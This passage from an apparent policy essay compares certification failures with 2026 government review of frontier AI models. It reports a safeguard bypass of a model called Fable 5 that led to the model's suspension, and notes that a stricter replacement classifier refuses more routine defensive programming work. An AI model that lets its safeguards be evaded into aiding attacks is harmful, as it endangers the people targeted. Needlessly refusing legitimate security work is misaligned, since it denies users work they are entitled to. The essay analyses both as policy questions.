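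Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government called Anthropic at 1 pm on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

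At 5.21 pm Anthropic received an export-control directive barring every foreign national from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 approved American organisations. Three days later, the Pentagon and the NSA had still not signed off, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

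### Each side's account

Officials complained as much about Anthropic's attitude as about the flaw. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources told the broadcaster that the government had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the new order. Another official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Officials also claimed the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and unreachable.

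A source close to Anthropic denied there had been a retreat and said the company's executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The company said it had never refused to fix anything, because the first call included a demand to withdraw the model but no technical details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

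Anthropic's best evidence came from comparisons with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models the company named could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

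Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, said that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reported that the abilities Amazon described were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Officials, however, told Fox Business that the workaround had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, but they have not published evidence for this.

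The government's case has support beyond what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, observed that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If users could easily get around those safeguards, the public version would be dangerous too. Anthropic had also conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who saw a minor flaw in the safeguards could reasonably worry that it would lead to a larger one.

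### The price of the fix

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Security professionals had already complained that Fable refused routine defensive work. If a stricter classifier diverts one more session in every hundred to a weaker model, a service that handles ten million sessions a day will divert 100,000 more each day. Hardly anyone outside the company can count these small false refusals.

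Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialists thought well of the protections Fable had when the government ordered it off the market. But because of the halt on publishing evaluations, the public has only a summary of their opinion from Anthropic, the company under review.

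Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his office had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any power to require such approval. The directive banning Fable 5 relied instead on export-control law, which some export-control experts argued did not give the government authority to impose the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

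### A real error or visible blame?

The decision to suspend Fable is easier to defend than the decision to keep it suspended. Suppose leaving the model online for two weeks would do 1,000 units of harm if the bypass unlocked Mythos-level hacking, and suspending it would do 50 units of harm through lost work either way. Suspension is then the right choice if the chance that the bypass is dangerous is above 5 per cent. An official who had just heard from Amazon might have put that chance at 20 per cent. After someone showed that ordinary models could do the same things, it might have fallen to 1 per cent.

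Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already made this comparison. Officials had good reason to check it themselves, but running the same requests through a few public models should not take 18 days.

Fear of blame could also explain the timing. Before Thursday night, an attack using Fable would mainly have embarrassed Anthropic. After that, reporters could have shown that senior officials had received a warning from Amazon and done nothing. But suspending the model also risked blame, because the people it hurt knew what they had lost. Dozens of security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. The FDA also reversed drug rejections in 2026 after public criticism.

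A third possibility is that the government was already hostile to Anthropic. The Pentagon had been trying to label the company a supply chain risk. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the directive may have been ready before Fable came out. The Post traced the conflict partly to Anthropic's decision on 2 June to give 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. If that is right, Amazon's warning was more the occasion for the directive than its cause. But the government could also have prepared a directive early as sensible planning for a dangerous model.

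Several documents would help to settle the question.

- Amazon's full report and any follow-up tests would show whether the technique worked on tasks that weaker models could not do. If it did, the government corrected a real error.
- CAISI's results from before the launch would show whether officials already knew of similar weaknesses. If they knew and did not object, their opinion of the risk probably changed because other people had found out about it.
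- Dated drafts of the directive would show whether officials wrote it in response to the bypass.
- The government's reasons for lifting the controls would show what it had wanted fixed. The directive concerned foreign users, but the new classifier blocks a technique and does not check anyone's nationality.

The government has released none of these. The public evidence fits a reaction to an alarming warning better than the correction of a proven mistake. But most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government may have classified evidence that points the other way.

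### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's next release went through a similar review without a public dispute. On 26 June the company gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested the limited release and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration gave the go-ahead for a broad release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

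The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a government request is not really voluntary if the government has just shut down a competitor's product. The libertarian Cato Institute largely agrees. It dislikes FDA-style approval but considers the informal system worse in some ways, because Congress did not define the government's powers and companies have no published standard to meet and no way to appeal. Formal approval does not guarantee openness, since the FDA appeared to stop publishing its rejection letters in November, though the companies it rejects still receive them.

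Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed, PYMNTS reported. Officials gave Axios a rule of thumb in June, saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. This explains why they left GPT-5.5 alone even though it could find the same flaws as Fable. However, outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

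The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August it showed the document to more than ten AI companies. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Three officials shared responsibility for the work, and the White House had put no single department in charge. Five Democratic senators had written to ask what standards the government used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

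The framework covers closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, but not open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes experts who feared that this would help Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models. A week later, the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as the US government did with Fable, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models.

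In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework over smaller developers that have not. There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. That does not justify hiding who decides, how long a review takes or how a company can challenge the result.

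The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It is unclear whether the framework contributed to that decision, but AISI had come closer than any other tester to a universal jailbreak of Fable before that model's launch.

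By early November the administration had also refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The administration kept reorganising the work too. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)), which explains the testing centre's new name. In early October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026)). Bills before Congress would replace these arrangements with a statute.

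### Do the testers vouch for a model?

Governments that test models have mostly avoided calling them safe. When the British government founded AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release it. In the United States, CAISI's official list of tasks includes evaluating models but not certifying or approving them, though this omission is weaker than an explicit disclaimer. When the two countries' institutes tested a Claude model in 2024, they called the work an evaluation, as in the title of NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

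Lutnick's use of the word "approve" weakens this caution. A hospital choosing software is more likely to notice a cabinet member's announcement than a list of tasks on an agency's website. Developers also cite government testing to defend their safeguards, as Anthropic did on 12 June.

### Could a victim sue the government?

Suppose the government tests a model, and a criminal later uses it to disable a hospital's computers. A patient dies, and the family sues the United States for testing the model carelessly. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim, so the answer has to be inferred from the vaccine and aircraft cases.

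The government would probably be immune under the two-step test from *Berkovitz*, which protects a decision if officials had discretion and the decision was open to policy analysis. The order lets officials design the benchmarks and does not require them to block any model. Deciding whether to object to a release means weighing the risk of attacks against the model's value to defenders and the economy, which is clearly a policy judgment. Section 5(c) prevents the family from claiming rights under the order itself, but it does not repeal the Federal Tort Claims Act.

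The family's best argument would be that staff broke a binding internal rule. If the classified process required staff to run a particular test on every covered model and they skipped it, the exception would not apply, because they had no discretion to skip it. This would be very hard to prove, because the rule and the test results would both be secret. A simple error, such as recording a failed test as a pass, might also fall outside the exception, since an appeals court once held that comparing vaccine samples was a matter of scientific judgement, not policy.

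Even then, the family would have to show that the government owed them a duty of care and that its mistake caused the death. Under a purely voluntary system, the government could argue that the developer was free to release the model whatever the test results. That argument weakened in June 2026, when officials showed they could take a model off the market within a day. If the family relied on the word "approve", the government could also cite the Act's exclusion of claims based on misrepresentation. If the hospital were in another country, the exclusion of foreign injuries would bar the claim, as it did for the families of the Ethiopian Airlines passengers.

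## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. "Legal exposure" refers to the certifier, not the manufacturer.

| Case | Who examined the product | Who paid the examiner | Legal exposure | Who compensated victims | What the certifier did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | A government laboratory, mostly from companies' records | Taxpayers | Liable only for breaking binding rules | Cutter; for Orimune, Lederle and the US government | Tightened testing at once |
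| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Boeing | Immune for policy choices and injuries abroad | Boeing | Took back powers, then returned some in 2025 |
| Metal hips | FDA staff, by comparison with older hips | Taxpayers and company fees | Usually immune | Johnson & Johnson | Became strict about metal hips, changed 510(k) little |
| Mediator | French agency staff and outside experts | The agency, though some experts had company links | State liable for any fault; agency convicted | Servier, almost entirely | Reorganised; effect on decisions unknown |
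| PIP implants | TÜV Rheinland, mainly by auditing procedures | PIP | Liable in France, not in Germany | TÜV in part; PIP's insurer for implants fitted in France | Kept certifying, under stricter EU rules |
| Diesel cars | Technical services, or carmakers under supervision | Carmakers | No known award of damages | Carmakers paid buyers; nobody paid people made ill | Germany's KBA ordered recalls and set up its own tests |
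| FDA drug review (Vioxx) | FDA staff, from companies' trials | Taxpayers and company fees | Usually immune | Merck | Approved fewer drugs for a time |
| Claude Fable 5 | Government testers, private firms and Anthropic | Taxpayers, for the government testers | Probably immune, but untested | No known victims | Suspended the model, then let it return with a new safeguard |

Manufacturers paid most of the compensation whether or not the certifier had done its job. Certifiers paid substantial sums only when the manufacturer was bankrupt, as PIP was, or when officials had broken a binding rule, as in the Orimune case. Most certifiers became stricter immediately after the harm. The FAA later became less strict, and the EU loosened its device rules, once it was obvious that delays were hurting manufacturers or patients.

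Most of these cases were included because something went wrong, which limits what the comparison can prove. A feature that all the failures share may be just as common among the successes. For example, every certifier in the table relied heavily on information from the applicant, but so did the FDA when Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market.

### Three explanations of lax approval

One possible explanation is that certifiers are lenient with applicants who fund or staff them. This fits the MAX, PIP and diesel cases well but fits Cutter badly, because taxpayers funded the government laboratory and its scientists did not work for the company. The laboratory depended on Cutter for information instead.

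Lack of expertise only partly explains these failures. The FAA had too few engineers and the KBA did not road-test cars, but in several cases somebody qualified had noticed the problem. Bernice Eddy saw paralysed monkeys, a Boeing representative asked about the single sensor, and a doctor in Marseille reported a damaged heart valve. Their warnings did not change the decision. Hiring more experts would not have helped much if managers had ignored them too.

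The American diesel regulators had better laboratories than the KBA, but their advantage lay in what they did after approval, because they too had initially approved the rigged cars. AEI's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment*, a think-tank commentary, notes that Volkswagen certified its own compliance in the United States and the Environmental Protection Agency then issued the certificate.

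Immunity explains the least about why some certifiers missed problems and others caught them. TÜV Rheinland had no immunity and still failed to notice that there were no silicone orders in 2004. The Environmental Protection Agency probably had as much protection from lawsuits as the FAA, yet it helped expose Volkswagen. Liability may still matter, because a certifier responds to the liability it expects. In 2004, TÜV may not have expected to be liable to patients, since courts took many more years to decide that it could be.

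### The Gujarat experiment

The cases can't properly separate these causes, because several were often present at once. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the incentives of private auditors. Since 1996, the most polluting factories had been required to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid. They paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

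The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
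- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Auditors under the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

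The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the fall was 0.11 standard deviations.

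Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skills were the same in both, so lack of expertise cannot explain the false reports. The old rules had also let the regulator strike off auditors who lied, but that threat achieved little when hardly anybody checked their readings.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most, but two findings offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants outside the new system, which suggests the checks had an effect of their own. Even with all four changes, auditors reported too many readings just under the limit.

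Back-checks would work better for some products in the table than for others. An unannounced test of a few PIP implants would have found the wrong gel, but repeating the early Vioxx trials would probably not have revealed the heart attack risk.

### Competition for lenient inspectors

The Gujarat auditors were lenient partly because a factory could take its business elsewhere. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013) studied the same pressure in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs were worth far more to the station than the test.

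Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent. For every 100,000 cars tested, about 90 of the 7,000 that failed would have passed with one more rival nearby. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. This makes it more likely that pass rates rose because stations were competing for customers, and not because cars in busy areas were cleaner.

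Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that the first competitor causes most of the harm, which would explain the small effect in New York, where stations already had many competitors. They studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each area. About half of the areas had only one firm. When a new firm arrived, existing stations' pass rate for the combined emissions and safety inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The rise was largest where the new firm ended a monopoly. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent, so stations failed about half as many cars as before.

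Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new station opened. The existing firms seemed to be building a reputation for leniency in advance, even though the government could take away their concessions. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they also found almost no effect.

Barahona and colleagues estimate that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 per cent after a new firm arrived. This estimate is less certain than the pass rates, because the government usually added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, and more traffic could also have raised pollution. They found no effect on road accidents.

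One recommendation for Chilean vehicle inspections is to give each area to a single firm, or to assign drivers to stations and charge them for switching. Drivers might lose some convenience, since inspections became 26 per cent shorter after competition arrived, though it is unclear how much of that came from better service and how much from less careful work. If certifiers of medical devices and cars behave like Chilean inspectors, reducing the number of European certifiers from 80 to 50 would do little to remove the pressure to be lenient, because manufacturers would still have plenty of choice. Assigning a certifier to each manufacturer would address the problem more directly.

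### Would liability make regulators more careful?

Lawsuits are another way to penalize leniency, but American courts have worried about the side effects. In *The Discretionary Function Exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act*, a study for a federal advisory body, Cass (1987) quotes a judge who gave two practical reasons for immunity: the threat of damages could make officials timid, and large, unpredictable awards could drain public money.

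Cass thought that even a rule punishing only careless officials could make careful ones too cautious, because courts sometimes wrongly find careful officials careless. Suppose an agency reviews a drug properly and expects it to do $2 billion of good and $100 million of harm. If a court has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly finding the review careless, approval exposes the government to an expected $10 million in damages. The agency receives none of the $2 billion, so refusing the drug looks cheaper to it.

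He did not apply this argument to everything governments do. When a government builds a dam, supervisors and contractors face pressure to save money, and skimping on materials is harder to see than overspending. Liability for careless construction offsets some of that pressure. Officials who approve drugs already have more to fear from a visible injury than from the less visible harm of a patient missing a treatment, so liability could worsen their existing bias against approval.

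Supporters of liability disagree about whom to sue. Peter Schuck, an American law professor, argued in his 1983 book *Suing Government* that governments should pay more often but individual officials should have more protection, because officials who fear ruin will avoid making decisions. Cass agreed that officials worry less when the government pays, but thought the difference might shrink in a disaster. Someone already facing bankruptcy has little more money to lose, whereas an official can still lose years of work and a career over a huge claim against the government.

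Giesen (2006), in *Regulating regulators through liability*, saw no good reason to give supervisors special immunity. He argued that ordinary civil law already prevents excessive awards, because claimants must meet demanding conditions to win. The French rulings on TÜV support him to some extent, because they tied TÜV's liability to a discrepancy it should have noticed.

Daryl Levinson, another American law professor, questioned this effect in *Making Government Pay* (2000), arguing that governments respond to political incentives, not directly to financial ones. A company that pays damages loses profits, while a government can pass the expense on to taxpayers. If voters don't notice the payment or don't mind it, officials have little reason to change. In the United States, the money usually doesn't come from the agency's own budget.

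De Mot and Faure, in *State Liability*, think this is overstated. Politicians may leave office before a case ends, but civil servants often stay, and they care about their agency's budget and reputation. Voters are also a poor substitute for courts, because they rarely hear about individual accidents and have other issues to vote on. Their reply is plausible, but De Mot and Faure acknowledge that there is no good evidence on whether liability deters public bodies.

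The available figures suggest that the financial threat is usually small. Dijkstra (2009), in *Liability of financial regulators*, cites research by the legal scholar David Cohen, which found that legal exposure never exceeded 0.2 per cent of a government department's budget. Dijkstra concluded from a model, rather than from observed behaviour, that Dutch financial regulators were more likely to take too little care than to become defensive. They could buy insurance, and a deposit guarantee scheme covered many of the people who might otherwise have sued.

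Better data exist for doctors, who tend to overestimate their risk of being sued. Researchers have linked fear of lawsuits to unnecessary tests, extra paperwork and a reluctance to treat high-risk patients. Officials might react similarly, asking for another trial as a doctor would order another scan. But doctors are often accused personally, while officials can usually rely on the government's lawyers and money. The evidence from drug review concerns criticism by Congress, the press and patients, so it does not isolate the effect of lawsuits either.

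Many governments have limited regulators' liability anyway. *Liability of Financial Supervisors and Resolution Authorities*, a comparison of European and other major legal systems, describes a growing tendency to protect financial supervisors. The Netherlands was considering such a limit by January 2012, according to De Brauw's *Bill limiting liability of financial supervisors*. Comparing a regulator's decisions before and after such a change would provide much better evidence than either side's theory.

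### Stricter standards and more careful examination

Blame can reduce false approvals in two ways, which people who argue about it often confuse. It can raise the standard for approval, so that a certifier accepts less risk. It can also make the certifier examine the evidence more carefully and so judge the risk more accurately. A higher standard causes the certifier to reject more good products, while more careful examination causes it to reject fewer.

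Suppose 200 products need approval and 20 are harmful. The certifier stops 12 of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 18 good ones. If it applies a stricter standard to the same evidence, it might stop 16 harmful products but refuse 54 good ones. If it keeps its standard and examines the evidence better, it might also stop 16 harmful products but refuse only 9 good ones. The two reforms look equally effective if we count only the harmful products that get through.

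The Gujarat experiment improved the examination without changing the pollution limits. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, describe a state that did the reverse. When it tightened its limits on car emissions, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Repairs are unlikely to explain such a sudden improvement, and a stricter limit achieves little if inspectors can adjust the results to meet it.

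The approval cases usually combine better examination with a change of standard. After Cutter, the government mainly improved its examination, testing more vaccine at more stages. The FDA's reversal on the melanoma drug RP1 looks more like a change of standard, although an advisory committee had also reexamined the evidence.

The effect of blame probably depends on what people blame the certifier for. If every death after an approval brings a hearing, officials can protect themselves by approving less. If they are in trouble only for skipping a required test or ignoring a warning, they can protect themselves by doing the test or following up on the warning. *Berkovitz* and the French rulings on TÜV are closer to the second kind of blame. Their weakness is that a certifier can also avoid blame by writing fewer binding rules or looking at fewer records.

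Approvals can fall because a certifier is examining products more carefully, which takes time, or because it has raised its standard. What happens to the delayed products is a better guide to the cause than the fall itself. A certifier that eventually approves most of them on the old terms has probably been examining them more carefully, whereas one that refuses products it would once have approved on the same evidence has raised its standard.

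## Proposed approval regimes for frontier models

Three detailed American proposals for vetting frontier models appeared in June and July 2026, two from leading developers and one from members of Congress. None had become law by the autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and that leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on the 29th. The proposals differ most in who could stop a release, and so in who would take the blame for a bad decision.

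### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. It could not block the release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

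If the model then caused a disaster, most of the blame would fall on the developer, especially if it had ignored a recommendation. The blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, so victims could presumably still sue. People would blame CAISI only if it had missed the danger or run out of time. The design favours release overall, since CAISI cannot refuse a model. Nobody could therefore accuse it of a false refusal, and its staff would lose little by recommending too many safeguards. Staff who were unsure about a model could also let the deadline pass, which would leave no mistaken finding on record.

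Before 1962, American drug law also let a product through if the deadline passed, but the FDA could at least say no.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares the blueprint's title, points out that the deadline weakens the requirement most when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can evaluate two models a month and developers submit five, three will be released untested, however dangerous they are. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. CAISI would also need money to compete with AI companies for staff, and an earlier House draft implied a budget of only about $100 million a year.

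### Anthropic's menu of blocking powers

Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's and two days before the government made it withdraw Fable 5. Khan likens the company's plan to the FAA's testing system, with the government able to block or reverse the release of models that do badly. The framework itself is less definite, giving legislators a range of enforcement options, including a lighter one they could start with.

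The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would hire at least one independent evaluator to review the developer's own assessment of the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then intervene in four situations.

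- The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, and another would make it ask a court for every remedy.

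If Congress adopted both safeguards, the evaluator would take much of the blame for a false approval, because the agency could say that it had no grounds to intervene. The evaluator, the agency and the judge would share the blame for a false refusal. Officials would have good reason to check that evaluators had done their work, and little reason to refuse a model out of general unease. The weakness is that the agency might have to wait for a new assessment before it could act on evidence that an evaluator was wrong, such as an intelligence service's finding that criminals had broken a model's safeguards.

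Complying with the framework's rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. The framework therefore avoids a problem with premarket approval of medical devices, where FDA approval can leave an injured patient with nobody to sue.

### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed assessors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five cosponsors, including a Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the floor.

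Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would license private assessors called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

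1. The IVO examines the developer's models, records and staff, and reports at least every six months to the developer and the department.
2. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended corrections.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

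The IVO is a certifier in practice because an unfavourable report could lead to a government order. However, it does not approve individual releases, and the bill sets no penalty for simply declining its advice.

#### When an IVO loses its licence

The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it found that models the IVO had verified were not safe enough, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer had not carried it out. An IVO that worked carefully but missed a fault nobody could have found would still lose its licence.

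This rule encourages IVOs to report every fault they can imagine. An IVO that lists 50 possible faults, each with a drastic remedy, has some protection if the developer ignores the list and one of the faults proves real. The developer pays for any unnecessary remedies. The IVO's signed opinion on the developer's response limits this tactic, because a favourable opinion would make it harder for the IVO to blame the developer later.

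However, the developer chooses and pays the IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. If a client is worth $10 million a year and the licence is worth $50 million, the IVO profits from keeping the client happy unless doing so raises the chance of losing the licence that year by more than 20 percentage points. The department could increase that chance by ordering extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, like the back-checks in Gujarat. The bill allows these assessments but does not require them. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed.

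#### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, with one exception. People who suffered serious physical injury, or the families of those killed, could sue for wilful misconduct, but they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the department's rules could not be liable for wilful misconduct.

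The bill would make a certifier liable for wilful misconduct but not for ordinary carelessness. Under this rule, TÜV Rheinland would probably have owed nothing for missing the gap in PIP's silicone purchases. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that shields makers of emergency vaccines and drugs from liability. That law also set up a compensation fund, which the bill lacks.

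Developers get no equivalent immunity. The bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. But the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, so victims could probably still sue a developer for negligence.

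#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if there was no time to give one. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

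No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would have made it harder to use export controls against Fable 5, but officials could still act under another law if they gave a different reason. Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Fable 5's suspension lasted 18 days, so a similar one could end before any judge considered whether it was justified.

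After a disaster, the IVO would risk its licence and the developer would face lawsuits. The Secretary would be blamed mainly if he had failed to act on an IVO's warning, but he would also be blamed for a mistaken suspension. He would therefore have reason to leave a model alone until an IVO warned him about it, when suspending it before investigating would become much safer for him. Victims' families would struggle to sue the government because the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order, which leaves him discretion.

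### The EU's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses notified bodies for some AI products but not for frontier models as such. These bodies assess certain biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need a notified body. Developers assess most other high-risk systems themselves. These rules were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

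A notified body must carry suitable liability insurance unless its state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. After a false approval, an insurer might therefore pay victims whom a small certifier could not afford to compensate. But the duty to insure does not give victims a right to damages, and the PIP litigation showed how much that right can vary between countries. A developer can appeal against a refusal and can usually choose its notified body, so notified bodies still have a commercial reason to be lenient.

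The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models differently. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Commission can fine these developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but they don't need approval before releasing one. The Commission is more exposed to blame for reacting slowly to a dangerous model than for letting it onto the market.

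### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing and a veto based on the results. The paper argues that this approach works for drugs because of several conditions that AI does not yet meet.

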